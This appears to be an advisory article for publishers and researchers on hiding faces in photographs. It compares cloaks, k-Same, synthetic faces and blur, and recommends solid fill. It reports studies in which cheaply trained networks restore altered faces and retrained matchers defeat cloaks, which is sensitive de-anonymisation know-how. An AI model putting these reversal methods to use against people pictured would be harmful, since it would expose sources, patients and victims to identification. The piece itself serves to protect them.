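Wei and colleagues compared averaged faces, synthetic faces and cloaks in FDeID-Toolbox. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that three ordinary matchers accepted on Labeled Faces in the Wild, at a false match rate of 0.1%. It also shows how often a classifier recognised the facial expression in another set of photographs, where random guessing among seven expressions would be right 14% of the time.

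| Treatment | Same-person pairs accepted | Expression recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 70.5% |
| Chameleon, a cloak | 92–98% | 70.3% |
| TIP-IM, a cloak | 79–93% | 68.9% |
| WeakenDiff, a diffusion-model edit | 43–56% | 65.4% |
| CIAGAN, a synthetic face | 6–8% | 29.0% |
| k-Same, groups of ten | 3–4% | 20.3% |
| k-Same-Select, groups of five | Under 1% | 15.9% |

Every treatment in the table that kept acceptance below 10% also made most expressions unreadable to the classifier. Those low acceptance rates are only weak evidence of protection, because nobody had retrained the matchers. Cloaks had high acceptance rates even against these matchers, which is strong evidence that they fail. The toolbox tuned its cloaks to mislead ArcFace, and they worked even less well against CosFace and AdaFace. After retraining, Guo and colleagues' matcher found the right picture for about nine in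 ten TIP-IM queries, so cloaks are unsuitable for hiding anyone.

k-Same-Select has a different drawback. The toolbox's version replaces a face with one of the similar faces in the group instead of their average. The published portrait then shows a real person, whom readers may mistake for the subject.

Wei and colleagues also combined treatments. When they applied a cloak to the output of k-Same-Select, the average acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 43.5%, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising sex rose from 60% to 88%. A cloak cannot restore a face that has already been removed, so the most likely explanation is that the software skipped the first step for many pictures and passed on the original face. A publisher who relies on automatic software should therefore check the final file, however strong each step is supposed to be.

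No method in the toolbox combined strong protection with nearly unchanged usefulness and high picture quality. This was almost inevitable because quality is measured by how closely the pixels match the original portrait, so even a perfectly convincing picture of somebody else would fail the quality requirement.

### When a network can reverse a generated change

Software can make a synthetic face in two ways. It can remove the original face and have a generator fill the gap using only the surrounding picture. The result cannot reveal more about the face than solid fill would, however realistic it looks. Alternatively, the generator can receive the original face and alter it, often to preserve expression, age or pose. The altered face may still contain the person's identity in a form that an ordinary matcher misses.

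Kashyap and Ali, in *GAN-Invert* (2026), tested whether an observer could recover the original face from portraits altered by ten methods of this second kind, including pixel shuffling, generated make-up and password-controlled changes of identity. They adjusted each method so that software could still judge age, sex, race and emotion with about 89% accuracy. For each method, they then trained a network to reverse the alteration, using pairs of original and altered celebrity portraits.

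Researchers tested the restoration networks on people who were not in the training data, and matched the restored faces with different photographs in a gallery of 1,000 people. ArcFace identified 19.5% of the altered faces on average before restoration and 87.1% afterwards. The rate after restoration was 74.9% for the most resistant method, and 80% and 91.9% for the two password-controlled methods, which were reversed without the passwords. Using a gallery of 5,000 people lowered accuracy by about 13% on average.

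Training the attack took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or about $12 for each method at the rental price Kashyap and Ali quote. Restoring a face then took about 17 milliseconds.

Kashyap and Ali also present a proof that a network can reverse any change of limited size almost exactly. The claim is too broad. Rounding every brightness value to the nearest multiple of ten changes no pixel by more than five levels, but faces that differed only in the lost digits become identical, and no network can tell them apart. The experiments are much better evidence. In them, restoration became unstable once an alteration moved the face's embedding far enough from the original, but by then software could no longer judge the other traits reliably. The study did not test solid fill, k-Same or DP-Pix.

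A face generated without access to the original can still harm a real person who resembles it. In their survey, Wei and colleagues require that a treated face match neither the subject nor anyone else. A generator can break this rule by producing a face that resembles someone in its training data. A publisher should search for accidental matches before using a synthetic face, and tell readers that the face is not real.

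### Why many publishers keep blur

The strongest objections to solid fill are about its effect on readers. anlen and Ivens explain that human rights groups and news organisations use blur because it hints at a human presence, keeps the emotion of a scene and does not draw attention to itself. A row of black squares can make victims look less human. Croft and colleagues cite research in which social media users strongly disliked rectangles over faces.

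These are good reasons to avoid black squares, but they don't make blur safe. A stock face or a fixed neutral colour is less jarring than a black square and doesn't leave the subject's features in the file. Any softened edge of the patch should lie entirely outside the head, because blending mixes in some of the original pixels.

In 2024, Human Rights Watch began filming people who need anonymity facing away from the camera, behind an object or as a shadow, and keeping recognisable places out of the picture. This is safer than any later edit because no clear recording of the face exists for someone to steal or publish by mistake.

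Experts who spoke to anlen and Ivens also suggested replacing a face with a generated one and then blurring it, so that anyone who reverses the blur finds a fabricated face. When anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a crying child in an ambulance, the result looked like an older man screaming in pain, which is hard to defend as evidence of what happened to a child. The two also worry that uploading footage to a commercial tool could add a sensitive face to its training data. A publisher who uses this method should not give the generator the original face, since a generated version of the same person may preserve their identity.

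The third suggestion was to combine several weak treatments, such as shrinking, compression and noise. An attack then takes more work, but an observer who knows the steps can train a network on their combined effect, as Zhai and colleagues did with blur and compression. Such a combination is therefore no substitute for solid fill when a source's safety depends on hiding the face.

Doctors have a harder problem, because a photograph may have to show a drooping eyelid or a rash across the cheeks. Covering the rest of the face can help, but the feature itself has to stay visible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises authors that masking the eyes does not adequately protect a patient's anonymity, and that they need informed consent if there is any doubt. That consent should cover an identifiable photograph, since the patient cannot rely on the mask.

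Some datasets also need the face, such as videos used to estimate heart rate from tiny colour changes in the skin. In Wei and colleagues' toolbox, the average error was 0.39 beats per minute with clear faces and 0.40 with blur, but 17.56 with a black mask and over 23 with k-Same. Blur keeps such data useful but leaves the participants identifiable. A safer approach is to publish only the measured pulse or expression labels, and give approved researchers access to the videos under a contract, with the participants' consent.

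There is little reason to keep facial detail in pedestrian-tracking datasets, since covering the faces hardly affected the systems that Dietlmeier and colleagues tested. Because such systems can still track people whose faces are covered, access to these datasets needs to be restricted even after the faces are covered.

### Recommendations for four kinds of picture

| Picture | Recommended treatment | Further protection | What to avoid |
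|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered source | Do not record the face. If a recording exists, use solid fill over the whole head, and over the body if it is recognisable. | Ask someone the source trusts to look for clues in the final file. | Blur, mosaics, cloaks and edited versions of the source's own face |
| Patient photograph | Crop to the affected area. If the face must be visible, publish only with consent to an identifiable picture. | Check that no uncovered copy is online. | A bar over the eyes as a substitute for consent |
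| Research dataset | Use solid fill if the research does not need faces. Otherwise, publish measurements and restrict access to the pictures. | Test with retrained matchers and report results by person. | k-Same with changing groups, and DP-Pix chosen for its guarantee alone |
| Street imagery | Fill every detected head automatically with one fixed neutral colour. | Measure how many faces the detector misses, and remove pictures on request. | Relying on face covering alone outside clinics or at protests |

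For street imagery, the face detector may matter more than the choice of colour. If it misses 1% of 100,000 faces, the company publishes 1,000 unprotected faces. Setting the detector to cover doubtful areas too would hide some shop signs and statues, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of finding more people.

A publisher may still choose to blur an ordinary bystander's face when the likely harm is small, accepting some risk that the person will be identified.

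### Pictures already published

anlen and Ivens ask whether organisations should reassess the blurred pictures they have already published. They should, starting with people whom identification could endanger. Old pictures of witnesses, protesters and victims of abuse deserve attention before millions of street scenes.

The publisher should replace a risky picture with a solid-filled version, or remove it if readers no longer need it. The new patch must extend beyond the old blur, because pixels near the blur's edge may contain traces of the face. The publisher should not use a different blur or mosaic, because an observer who has saved the old version could combine the two, while a solid patch gives that observer no new information about the face.

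The publisher should replace or delete all the copies it controls, not just the picture on the page. Websites often keep thumbnails and resized copies at separate addresses, and the same picture may be in social media posts, newsletters or partners' archives. The publisher should then ask partners and search engines to update their copies. It shouldn't announce a list of the weakest pictures, because that would direct attackers to them.

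Deleting a published picture may protect the person in it from future searches, but it doesn't remove copies that strangers have already saved. If the picture could still put the person in danger, the publisher should contact them through a safe channel, explain that software may be able to identify them and ask what help they need. They may also have to take precautions against someone who already has the picture.
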